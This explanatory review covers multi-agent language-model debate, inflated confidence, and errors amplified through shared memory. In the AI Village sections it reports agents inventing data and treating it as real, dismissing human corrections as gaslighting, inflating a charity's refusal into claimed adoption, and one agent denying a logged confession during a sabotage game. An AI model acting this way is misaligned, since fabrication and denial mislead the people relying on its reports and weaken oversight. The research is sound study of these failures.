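Real debates can look a lot like copying. Batra and colleagues examined groups that began with a 2–1 split and were unanimous after three rounds of debate. Depending on the model, 73% to 83% of these groups settled on the original majority's answer, compared with about 73% expected under the copying rule.

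Under the copying rule, being right does not make an answer more likely to be copied. Debate can do better than copying if right answers come with better arguments or if an agent brings in new evidence, but it can do worse if wrong answers are easier to defend. Whether debate helps therefore depends on the task and the models, and results have differed between experiments.

### When debate improves answers

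Pitre and colleagues compared the majority answer in the first round of debate with the final answer. Overall, debate corrected about 34% of wrong majorities and overturned about 9% of right ones. On the medical questions in MedQA, it corrected about 61% of wrong majorities. On ethics questions, it corrected only 11% of wrong majorities and overturned 17% of right ones.

The MedQA result is encouraging but hard to interpret. The first-round majority was right in only about 7% of those debates, well below chance for a multiple-choice test. Many first answers were probably missing or unreadable. If so, some of the apparent corrections were agents giving a usable answer for the first time. Batra and colleagues warn that counting unreadable answers as wrong made debate look better than it was in their data, because those answers were most common before the first exchange.

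They therefore also compared only the questions on which every agent had given a readable answer. On these, debate beat the initial vote by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma, and by 0.5 points for Llama, which could be due to chance. Debate also ended with all three agents agreeing on a wrong answer for a larger share of questions than reflection did, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

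Bertalanič and Fortuna found less benefit. They gave difficult maths and science questions to teams of ten small models under three conditions. In debate, agents saw the other nine agents' reasoning. In self-correction, they saw only their own previous answer. In the third, they saw reasoning about unrelated problems, which makes the prompt longer without adding relevant information.

Qwen2.5-7B answered 25.6% of the maths questions correctly in a single attempt and 58.8% after debate. The controls scored higher, with self-correction at 61.0% and reading about unrelated problems at 63.2%. The improvement came from having several agents and several attempts, and the peers' relevant reasoning added nothing.

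In all six combinations of model and test, teams that corrected themselves were more accurate than teams that debated, though the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used between 2.1 and 3.4 times as many tokens. In a preliminary test with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, 96.5% of agents agreed with their team's most common answer after debate, compared with 79.3% after self-correction. The debating teams were right 58.6% of the time, and the self-correcting teams 63.0%.

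Retrieving new evidence reduced failures much more clearly than adding agents did. When Pitre and colleagues let agents retrieve documents for questions that required several facts, the failure rate fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven had no significant effect on failures. For the release team, this suggests having one agent check the backup job before asking more agents to discuss the note.

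### How much independence survives a debate

A debate can make individual agents more accurate but their vote less useful. The table gives examples from *The Cost of Consensus*, comparing the average accuracy of a team's agents with the accuracy of the team's vote, in percent.

| Model and test | Condition | Average agent | Team vote | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Debate | 56.1 | 58.8 | 2.7 |
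| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Self-correction | 54.0 | 61.0 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | Debate | 36.9 | 39.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | Self-correction | 32.2 | 41.0 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science and logic | Debate | 43.8 | 45.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science and logic | Self-correction | 42.4 | 47.7 | 5.3 |

In these three cases, agents that debated were individually more accurate than agents that worked alone, but their teams were less accurate because the agents had become too similar for a vote to correct many of their mistakes.

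Batra and colleagues measured this loss using the effective number of independent votes. They ran some debates for twelve rounds and looked at questions on which the three agents had initially disagreed. By the end, three debating agents were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model, compared with between 1.70 and 2.10 for agents that only reflected.

By round twelve, between 94% and 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups that reflected. Few debating agents were still changing their answers at that point. An observer could not tell from this stability alone whether the agents had tested their conclusion thoroughly or merely stopped disagreeing.

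A release manager who counts three such agents as independent votes will be too confident, even if no agent ever states a higher number.

The agents in this experiment were copies of small models, and every agent saw every message. The researchers don't claim that the same figures hold elsewhere. The comparison with reflection is still useful because both groups had the same models, questions and number of rounds, but only the debating agents could see each other's answers.

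### Stated confidence after discussion

Pitre and colleagues recorded the confidence that agents stated in each round, on a scale from 0 to 100. Confidence rose by an average of 10.49 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer, compared with 5.54 points in debates that ended with a right answer.

| Outcome of the debate | Rise in confidence | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.54 | 93.10 |
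| Wrong answer | 10.49 | 89.34 |

Subtracting the rises from the final figures gives an initial confidence of roughly 88 for right answers and 79 for wrong ones. Before discussion, this gap of about nine points gave some indication of which answers to trust. After discussion, the gap was under four points, and agents with wrong answers were almost as confident as those with right ones.

The larger rise may be partly a ceiling effect, because an agent that starts at 88 has less room to go up than one that starts at 79. Still, confidence rose even in debates that ended in error, where it should have fallen if discussion had exposed the mistakes. When agents changed their answers, their confidence also rose, by 10.56 points in debates that ended right and 7.42 points in those that ended wrong.

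Going over a question again might raise confidence by itself, as with the single agent that reads Monday's note three times. Pitre and colleagues did not report how confidence changed in agents that answered the same questions repeatedly without peers, so these figures don't establish that reading other agents' answers caused the rise.

Bertalanič and Fortuna included such a comparison. The table shows the mean confidence agents stated in round three, the share of agents that were right, and how many percentage points more confidence right agents stated than wrong ones.

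| Test | Model | Condition | Confidence | Accuracy | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5-7B | Debate | 97.9 | 56.1 | 2.4 |
| Maths | Qwen2.5-7B | Self-correction | 97.7 | 54.0 | 3.4 |
| Maths | Ministral 3 8B | Debate | 98.1 | 14.4 | 1.9 |
| Maths | Ministral 3 8B | Self-correction | 97.9 | 37.3 | 5.9 |
| Maths | Llama 3.1 8B | Debate | 89.3 | 36.9 | 7.4 |
| Maths | Llama 3.1 8B | Self-correction | 88.1 | 32.2 | 9.3 |
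| Science and logic | Qwen2.5-7B | Debate | 95.1 | 59.9 | 1.4 |
| Science and logic | Qwen2.5-7B | Self-correction | 93.5 | 62.2 | 4.2 |
| Science and logic | Ministral 3 8B | Debate | 98.9 | 59.0 | 0.5 |
| Science and logic | Ministral 3 8B | Self-correction | 98.2 | 63.5 | 2.5 |
| Science and logic | Llama 3.1 8B | Debate | 84.7 | 43.8 | 1.5 |
| Science and logic | Llama 3.1 8B | Self-correction | 85.9 | 42.4 | 3.1 |

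After debating the maths questions, Ministral agents stated 98.1 confidence but were right 14.4% of the time. The controls suggest that this was not groupthink, because debate lowered the agents' accuracy without raising their confidence. They were just as confident after correcting themselves, when 37.3% were right, and after reading about unrelated problems, when they stated 98.8 confidence and 25.3% were right. Their confidence had also been close to 100 before any exchange.

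These agents had not reached a consensus, even though they were nearly certain of their answers. On average, only 42.3% of a team shared its most common answer after debate, compared with 55.2% after self-correction. Seeing the others' reasoning apparently disrupted their own, since an agent that held the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time.

Across the table, stated confidence differs by less than two points between debate and self-correction. For Qwen and Ministral, this can be explained by confidence that was already near the maximum. Llama had more room to rise, yet its confidence was 1.2 points higher after debate than after self-correction on one test and 1.2 points lower on the other. In this experiment, reading peers' responses had little effect on how confident agents said they were.

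Debate made stated confidence less informative. In all six comparisons, the difference in confidence between right and wrong agents was smaller after debate than after self-correction. Stated confidence was not very informative even before any exchange, because 78% to 96% of the figures were exactly 100, depending on the model. A team that weights votes by confidence, or stops discussing once everyone is above 90, would rely on a number that barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

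### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments gave several agents the same outdated record and compared their confidence before and after discussion. Most used exam questions, whose answers don't change over time. Pitre and colleagues say their debates don't cover agents that work through shared files, memory or a common message board.

The effect could be weaker or stronger with an outdated note than with an exam question. It could be weaker because, if the note has a date, agents have an obvious reason to doubt it, and one of them might mention this during the discussion. It could be stronger because an agent can often check its arithmetic by reworking the problem, but it can't discover that a job broke on Tuesday by reasoning about Monday's note.

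A direct test could give teams of five agents the same outdated note and ask each agent for a probability before it sees any other answer. Some teams would then discuss the note, while agents in other teams would reread it alone for the same number of rounds. Comparing the two groups would separate the influence of peers from the effect of answering again. The test would also need cases where the note was still correct, to show whether confidence rose more when the note was wrong or rose regardless.

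The model's initial confidence would have to be well below 100 for any rise to be visible. The test should also record what each agent posts separately from the probability it states in private, and ask a reader who sees only the posts how likely the backup is to work. In the release example, those are three different numbers, and discussion could inflate the reader's estimate even if the agents' private probabilities stayed at 80%.

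## How endorsements written back into the record strengthen an error

After a discussion ends, the agents' conclusions often stay in the shared record, where later agents read them. This is called write-back. It is useful when the conclusions come from new work, but when they only repeat what the record already contained, an old claim looks better supported each time an agent uses it.

### The loop in the release example

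Suppose the release agents work one after another instead of together. On Wednesday the first agent reads Monday's note and adds the entry, "Backup confirmed from Monday's note, job not rechecked." The file gets long, so the agent software has a model shorten it, and the entry becomes "Backup job working, confirmed." Two more agents read this, find nothing to contradict it, and add their own confirmations. A second summary then replaces all the entries with "Backups verified several times."

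The last column of the table shows the confidence of the release manager who starts at 50% and multiplies her odds by 7/3 for every check she thinks someone has made.

| Step | What the record contains | Apparent checks | Actual checks | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, Monday | "Backup job working" | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| First agent | The note and "confirmed from Monday's note, job not rechecked" | 2 | 1 | 84.5% |
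| First summary | "Backup job working, confirmed" | 2 | 1 | 84.5% |
| Second agent | The summary and one new confirmation | 3 | 1 | 92.7% |
| Third agent | The summary and two new confirmations | 4 | 1 | 96.7% |
| Second summary | "Backups verified several times" | Several | 1 | Depends on her guess |

Her estimate should stay at 70% throughout, since only the engineer ever looked at the job.

The first summary causes most of the harm because it shortens "confirmed from Monday's note, job not rechecked" to "confirmed". The full entry makes clear that it adds no evidence, but a reader of the shortened one can't tell whether the agent checked the job or only read about it. The second summary drops even the number of confirmations. In earlier experiments, the models that double counted reports often had access to the source. Here, even a model that handled shared sources perfectly would lack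 the information it needed to identify them.

Correcting Monday's note would not remove the confirmations derived from it.

Failure First's *Verification hallucination in multi agent systems* describes something similar in a small project's files. Its agents kept a document of headline figures and added a new "Last verified" date with each edit, possibly without querying the database again. The document listed 220 results as lacking a verdict from a language model, when the real number was 6,342. If 220 was right when an agent first wrote it, this is a real case of what the release example describes. However, this is one project's account of its own mistake, and its explanation is an untested interpretation.

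### Estimates that return to their sender

Engineers who build sensor networks have the same problem. Suppose one radar station sends its estimate of an aircraft's position to another station, which combines it with its own and sends back the result. If the first station treats this result as new information, it counts its own reading twice. Engineers call this double counting data incest, and *Managing data incest in a distributed sensor network* (McLaughlin, Krishnamurthy and Challa, 2003) describes distributed sensor networks as prone to it.

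*Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, 2013) gives an example with restaurant reviews. A diner posts a poor rating, which influences a second diner to post one too. The first diner returns to the site, takes the second rating as confirmation, and posts another poor rating, which is now based partly on the diner's own earlier opinion.

Bayes' rule shows why this makes an estimate too certain. Let *Z<sub>A</sub>* and *Z<sub>B</sub>* be the information that agents A and B hold about some fact *x*. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) describes the correct way to combine their beliefs, which is to multiply them and divide out whatever both agents already had:

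*p*(*x* | *Z<sub>A</sub>* ∪ *Z<sub>B</sub>*) ∝ *p*(*x* | *Z<sub>A</sub>*) *p*(*x* | *Z<sub>B</sub>*) / *p*(*x* | *Z<sub>A</sub>* ∩ *Z<sub>B</sub>*).

An agent that doesn't know what information it shares with another agent will leave out the division. Suppose A has read Monday's note and is at 70%, while B knows nothing and is at 50%. In each exchange, both agents multiply their own odds by the odds the other reports. After one exchange both are at 70%, which is correct. After the second they are at 84.5%, and after the third at 96.7%. After the fourth they are at 99.9%, and each has counted the note eight times. With the division, the second exchange gives 7/3 × 7/3 ÷ 7/3 = 7/3, so both agents stay at 70%.

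Confidence grows faster here than in the release table because each agent passes on everything it has accumulated, while each release agent adds only one "confirmed". Agents that write updated probabilities into a shared file could therefore do more harm than agents that write a word like "confirmed".

Repeating an estimate doesn't improve it. If a station averages a position estimate with a copy of that estimate, the position stays the same, but the calculated error variance halves.

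The division requires a history of all the information each agent has sent or received, which becomes burdensome to keep in a large network. Covariance intersection is a cautious alternative that takes a weighted average of the estimates. If the same idea were applied to probabilities, two agents who both report 70% would stay at 70%, which is too low if they checked separately. Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, describe the method as often over-conservative.

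People are exposed to the same loop. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) reports an experiment with pairs of people in which 79% of the exchanges had a pattern that could return a participant's own opinion to them as evidence, and it attributes changed responses to this in 21%. The participants didn't record their private observations, so the researchers couldn't be certain that the returning opinions caused the changes.

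Hamdi and Krishnamurthy also propose a way to remove the repeated information, but it works only for some patterns of communication and requires whoever runs the site to know who saw whose ratings. They assume that the restaurant's quality stays fixed, so their model explains how an agent becomes too certain, but not what happens when the quality changes while the estimate is still circulating.

Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on a whole team in *The Cost of Consensus*, which shares its main title with Bertalanič and Fortuna's paper. They simulated four simple agents, not language models, searching a grid of 2,500 cells for a hidden target. Each agent assigned a probability to every cell. The team found the target more often when agents sent their five most probable cells and the probabilities at every step than when they sent only a best guess. Sending the longer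 list also drove the agents towards shared wrong beliefs, because they kept merging the same information. This couldn't be detected by measuring how closely the agents agreed, since they could agree equally closely whether they were right or wrong.

Agents converged on a wrong conclusion least often when each sent a message only after its uncertainty had changed by a set amount since its last message. This rule also cut the number of messages by more than 98%. However, it treats an agent that has seen something new the same as one that has only heard earlier information repeated. The rise in confidence from 80% to 95% in the original release example would be large enough to trigger a message at the threshold used.

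### Memory in the AI Village

The best-documented examples with language models come from the AI Village, the public experiment that Kozobarich observed for the magazine *Asterisk*. Every 40 actions, each agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it, and the summary goes into its prompt at the start of the next session.

Kozobarich found that agents often catch their mistakes within a session, because they can still compare their memory with the log of their actions. After several summaries, only the conclusion is left, so an agent may inherit a line such as "I checked the document thoroughly" without any of the uncertainty that once went with it.

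Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how this can lead an agent to treat a guess as fact. OpenAI's o3, starting with an empty memory file, got stuck creating a Twitter account and made up a placeholder name and password. Once a summary drops the word "placeholder", the made-up name looks like a real one. Tekofsky reports that o3 often invented data and later treated it as real, which she didn't find in the other agents.

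#### The document that did not exist

The list of 93 contacts that o3 invented in 2025 spread partly through memory files. According to *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which runs the Village, the other agents tended to take o3's claims at face value and save them as facts. One agent eventually tried to rebuild the missing list from its mailbox and produced a file containing the addresses of the agents themselves and the project's helpdesk.

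The agents also came to believe that they had lost responses to their event's signup form. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) includes a message from an organiser saying that one agent had probably hallucinated the responses, and then all of them had recorded the claim in memory. If so, their memory files seemed to confirm one another but all repeated the same invented claim.

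Kozobarich recounts a day-long search for a nonexistent document, which may be the same incident as the contact list. When humans told the agents that the document didn't exist, the agents took the correction as gaslighting and pointed to their logs. The logs accurately showed that the agents had searched for the document and discussed it, but not that it existed. An agent later wrote in a history of the Village that the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements", so any agent that reads this history will see the mistake presented as something to be proud of.

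#### The rejection that became a partnership

In October 2025 the agents built a tool that helps people find out which benefits they can claim, and emailed charities about it. Two people at Heifer International replied to two different agents, and both declined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed Heifer had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this gave them "social proof".

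The agents soon stopped mentioning the refusal. Tekofsky traces the claim through dozens of emails, in which the agents wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, then that a senior director had tested it, then that the charity had adopted it. Claude Opus 4.1 had understood its own rejection correctly, and its memory file contained both that rejection and Sonnet's claim of social proof. It still wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was "deploying globally". The loop can therefore occur even when no summary has deleted the correct information.

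The error may have reached the project's own history. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), a timeline written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, states that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener". Tekofsky rejects this claim because the replies only declined the request.

Write-back doesn't fully explain the exaggeration, however. The same Claude agents promoted a puzzle game, for which they had no misread letter and no shared claim of social proof. Their emails about it were mostly accurate at first, but after five or ten the agents began inventing players and testimonials. Agents writing persuasive emails apparently exaggerate even without a shared error, and the shared memory may mainly have led them to exaggerate the same claim.

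#### The confession the group came to doubt

AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) describes a game the agents played in March 2026. Each agent secretly rolled a die every morning, and any agent that rolled a one had to sabotage the day's work without being caught. Kozobarich reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the group chat that it had rolled a one. When another agent noticed, Sonnet denied it, and a third agent then produced the timestamped logs.

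The group talked itself out of believing a correct record of Sonnet's confession. In its denial, Sonnet insisted that the others had confused its private memory with the public chat. Some agents couldn't find the message, and the one that had spotted it apologised for "amplifying unverified information".

In the same game, the agents also voted out Claude Code after it had a technical failure. An organiser explained the next day that the failure was real, but one agent still wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". A later agent that reads this entry will see the accusation without the organiser's explanation.

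None of these cases involved stale information. The contact list was invented, the Heifer story began with a misreading and grew by invention, and the confession was a true record that the agents stopped trusting. The cases are also field observations without controls. Nobody ran the same agents with separate memories, so the cases can't establish how much the shared records contributed. The write-ups may also favor memorable incidents over the many days on which the records worked.

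### False memories in a controlled experiment

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* tested part of this process under controlled conditions. Its theme is the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory, such as that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. The researchers first had each of 13 models answer 4,838 multiple-choice questions on its own. They then instructed other agents to argue for a plausible wrong answer and had each model answer again.

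In "generic" groups, the other agents had no special roles and backed the wrong answer with misleading evidence. In "role-based" groups, one agent introduced the error, others supplied details, expert backing or agreement, and one expressed doubts before giving in. The model answered either in the same conversation or later in a new one, where it received only a short summary of beliefs that the researchers had condensed from the first conversation.

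The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Model | Alone | Generic, same conversation | Generic, from summary | Roles, same conversation | Roles, from summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.1 | 62.5 | 53.4 | 69.9 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 56.0 | 48.1 | 64.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5 | 17.6 | 36.0 | 13.6 | 41.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32.0 | 61.6 | 58.7 | 70.4 | 64.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5 | 28.7 | 24.1 | 45.9 | 40.9 |
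| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.9 | 49.7 | 41.2 | 57.0 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8 | 50.4 | 44.6 | 57.2 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6 | 70.3 | 88.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.2 | 60.4 | 37.0 | 60.6 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30.2 | 63.3 | 52.3 | 57.8 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.8 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 73.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.3 | 69.9 | 61.8 | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5 | 68.9 | 57.5 | 74.8 | 71.9 |

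Every model made more mistakes right after the group had argued for the wrong answer, even on general knowledge questions, where the models had been wrong only 9.4% of the time when answering alone. Generic groups overturned 48.1% of the models' correct answers on those questions.

Larger generic groups had more influence, up to a point. For GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share of correct answers that changed rose from about 37% with one agent to about 56% with seven, then levelled off. Seven confirmations in a record may therefore mislead an agent about as much as twenty.

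Role-based groups influenced the model most when they had six agents, and less as they grew larger. With nine or more agents, the model made fewer mistakes than it did alone. The researchers suggest that a large coordinated group made the model suspicious. The mix of roles also had to change as the group grew, so size may not be the only reason for the decline.

### How far weaker memory limits the loop

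In generic groups, 12 of the 13 models made fewer mistakes when they answered from the summary than in the same conversation. GPT-5 did slightly better with the summary than it had alone. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, with errors rising from 70.3% to 88.0%. The overall result is evidence against the simplest version of the loop, in which every summary makes a false claim stronger.

The results for role-based groups are harder to trust. The paper reports that after the summary, GPT-5 changed only 1.67% of the answers it had got right alone. Since it got 17.6% wrong alone, its total error rate could be at most about 19%, but the table lists 39.3%. The same two measures conflict for ten of the 13 models. Judged by error rates alone, the summary helped all 13, often by only two or three percentage points.

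For most models, then, one summary weakened a false claim without removing it. The release loop could behave differently for several reasons. One is that the models in this experiment had originally answered most of the questions correctly, so they could fall back on what they had learned in training once the persuasive conversation was gone. One defence in the study relies on the same knowledge. When the researchers told GPT-4o to begin from its own knowledge and demand good reasons for any change, generic groups overturned 17.8% of its correct answers in the same conversation, compared with 46.0% without the instruction. A release agent can't use this defence because its training taught it nothing about the backup job.

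The experiment also had only one summary, which the same model read alone. No agent added "confirmed" to it, and no other agent read the result. In the Village, the claim about Heifer grew as it passed between agents and through dozens of emails. The false claims in the experiment were planted, not outdated, and the researchers measured the model's answers instead of its confidence.

A claim can spread through a shared record even if most readers reject it, because its spread depends as much on how many agents read each entry as on how convincing the entry is. Suppose each entry persuades 40% of the agents that read it, and every persuaded agent adds an entry endorsing the claim. If each entry has one reader, the chance that the claim survives three passes is about 6%. If each entry has five readers, it produces two new entries on average, and the claim spreads.

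An endorsement written into a record can strengthen an error only if an agent later reads it, and many records are never read. Kozobarich found that Village agents wrote guides, histories and lists of lessons learned, then rarely opened them. Memory files are different because the software shows them to the agent at the start of every session.

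## When only one agent has the newer information

Suppose that on Wednesday morning the fifth release agent runs the backup job itself and sees it fail. The other four have read only Monday's note. The vote is four to one in favour of the release, and the majority is wrong.

If five agents had each checked the job separately, and each was right 70% of the time, a 4–1 majority would be right 92.7% of the time. But the four matching votes here all come from one observation on Monday, while the fifth comes from a newer, more direct one, and a majority vote gives all five equal weight regardless of what they are based on.

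The release manager can do better by weighing the evidence. As before, she starts at even odds, and the note multiplies the odds that the backup works by 7/3. Suppose a direct check gives the wrong result 5% of the time, so a reported failure multiplies those odds by 1/19. The correct odds are

7/3 × 1/19 ≈ 0.12,

which is a probability of about 11%. If she mistakes the four posts for four separate checks, she gets (7/3)<sup>4</sup> × 1/19 ≈ 1.56, or 61%. She would then think the backup probably works, even though she gave the direct check far more weight than any single post.

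She can do either calculation only if she hears about the failure. The fifth agent might see four confident posts, assume that its own check went wrong, and post "agreed" without mentioning the failure. Or it might report the failure, only for the others to dismiss it as a glitch because it contradicts the note and three colleagues' posts. Encouraging the agent to speak up helps in the first case but not in the second.

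### A hidden profile in numbers

Psychologists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s using tasks called hidden profiles. In these tasks, the facts everyone knows point to a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that only individual members know.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give an example of a three-member group with eleven equally convincing facts, seven for option A and four for option B. All three members know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. The other six facts for A are split among them, two each.

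| | Member X | Member Y | Member Z | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts for A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Facts for B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each member prefers B at first because they know four facts that favor B and three that favor A. If they all share everything they know, each learns four new facts for A and none for B, so the group should choose A.

But people rarely mention everything they know, and a fact that three people know has three chances to come up. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact they know. A fact that all three know then has a 65.7% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. On average the group hears 2.5 facts for A and 2.6 for B, so B is slightly ahead even though nobody deliberately withheld anything. Stasser and Titus also expected members to mention mostly facts that support their current preference, which would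 widen B's lead.

### How human groups handle unshared facts

Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member read all the information, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. When the researchers split the information so that each member saw only two of A's good points, 18% of the 38 groups chose A. The researchers had warned all the students that other members might hold different information.

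Discussion mostly reinforced the majority's initial preference. In 25 groups, three members initially favoured one candidate and the fourth favoured another. The majority's candidate won in 24 of them, and the remaining group chose a candidate nobody had favoured. These groups came from all the conditions, so the dissenter was not always right. But among the groups with split information, all seven that chose A had begun with at least two members who favoured A.

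Gigone and Hastie (1993), in *The Common Knowledge Effect*, studied the same tendency in three-person groups that judged students from short descriptions. The effect is that a fact influences a group's judgement more when more members knew it before the discussion. A meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. The name tags in CrossProfile had a related effect on language models.

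People also lose updates in both of these ways. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts than unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how good their decisions were.

Stating the facts isn't always enough, though. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about a hiring decision, then had them read the record of a discussion that contained all the information. They hardly ever solved the hidden profile. They had seen every fact and had no group to conform to, so the problem was how they weighed the new facts after forming a preference.

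### Hidden profiles with language models

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such decisions. In one, four agents must decide where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway up North Hill.

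Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that held all the facts. The researchers had kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents usually solved it with all the facts and rarely solved it with only their own share of the facts. This selection built in a large gap before discussion, but discussion then closed little of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1% in groups and 98.1% alone with all the facts.

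People did somewhat better than GPT-4.1 before and after discussion on the three tasks that both attempted. Discussion raised human accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4%. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.1 were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%.

To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways on 18 of the tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

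| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Structured exchange | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Every agent first discloses all its facts | 92.6 | 98.2 |

Once all the facts had been shared, the agents almost always chose correctly, so most errors came from facts that nobody had stated. In the structured exchange, each agent spent two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong. It then summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. This worked well even though nobody told the agents that they held different facts.

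Instructions alone were less effective. In a separate test on three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups reached 36.7% when told that their information differed and 46.7% when told to share everything. Discussion also tended to help larger groups less, improving results by 34.8 percentage points for three agents and 0.6 for seven. This trend is uncertain because the tasks differed between group sizes and each size above four had only five tasks.

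Anthropic ran a similar test on its own models in August 2026. Groups of four chose between two options in areas such as hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 episodes per model. Mythos 5 groups chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, worse than the 50% expected by chance, because the facts they shared pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

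The result for Mythos 5 suggests that stronger models can overcome much of the problem. HiddenBench, however, found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well it did in a group. The two studies may disagree because they used different tasks and models.

A group can also fail to adopt a right answer after an agent has stated it. Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, gave groups of three agents a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The agents ran on open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. When only one agent began with the right answer, 46% to 51% of the groups finished with a lower average score than that agent's starting score. In human groups the figure was 53% to 79%, though the sample was much smaller.

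Agents followed the majority more than people did, settled on an answer earlier, and more often failed to mention an answer that only one of them held. When the right answer survived, the agent that held it had usually restated it early and kept to it until the end. If the same is true of the release team, one post about the failed backup may not be enough.

### When a correct minority can grow

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, combine the two ways of losing an update in one mathematical model. Suppose almost every agent in a large team is wrong and a small minority is right. In each round, three things change the size of that minority:

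- A right agent sees that most others disagree. With probability *c* it withholds its dissent and posts the majority's answer, and with probability *a* it then adopts that answer itself. The minority loses a share *ca*.
- A right agent that speaks up may also have second thoughts. It reconsiders with probability *ρ* and ends up wrong with probability 1 − *r*. The minority loses a further share (1 − *c*)*ρ*(1 − *r*).
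- Each right answer that agents can see prompts some of the wrong agents to reconsider, and they reach the right answer with probability *r*. The minority gains a share (1 − *c*)*ρr*.

Adding these together, the minority changes each round by a factor of

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*, where *γ* = *ρ*(2*r* − 1).

It grows if this factor is above 1, which happens when *c* is below the critical withholding rate

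*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*).

For example, let *ρ* be 1, *r* be 0.8 and *a* be 0.5. Then *γ* is 0.6 and *c*\* is 0.6/1.1, or about 55%. The correct minority grows as long as agents withhold their dissent less than 55% of the time. If agents more readily adopt the answers they post, with *a* at 0.9, the limit falls to 40%.

For the release team, *r* is critical. Agents that reconsider by rereading Monday's note have no reason to end up right more than half the time. With *r* at 0.5, *γ* and *c*\* are both zero, and the minority can't grow however openly it dissents. For *r* to rise, the dissenting post has to include evidence of which answer is right, such as the result of the check, or the other agents have to check the job themselves.

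The researchers estimated these rates for nine language models by comparing what each agent posted with its answer to a separate, private query. The further a team's withholding rate was above its critical value, the less discussion improved on the initial vote. This pattern held on their own hidden-profile task, HiddenBench and a set of medical cases, but was unclear on a fourth benchmark, of multi-step questions. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it.

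In a follow-up with four models, the researchers controlled how often agents withheld dissent. When agents always posted the majority's answer, the benefit of discussion nearly vanished. When agents never withheld dissent, only GPT-4o-mini improved, because the other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private.

Models that reason at length before answering withheld dissent less often, but they were more likely to adopt the majority's answer in private as well. They benefited more from discussion with reasoning turned off. With it on, they tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it. GPT-4o-mini shared the decisive evidence more often and gained more from discussion, though it was the weaker model.

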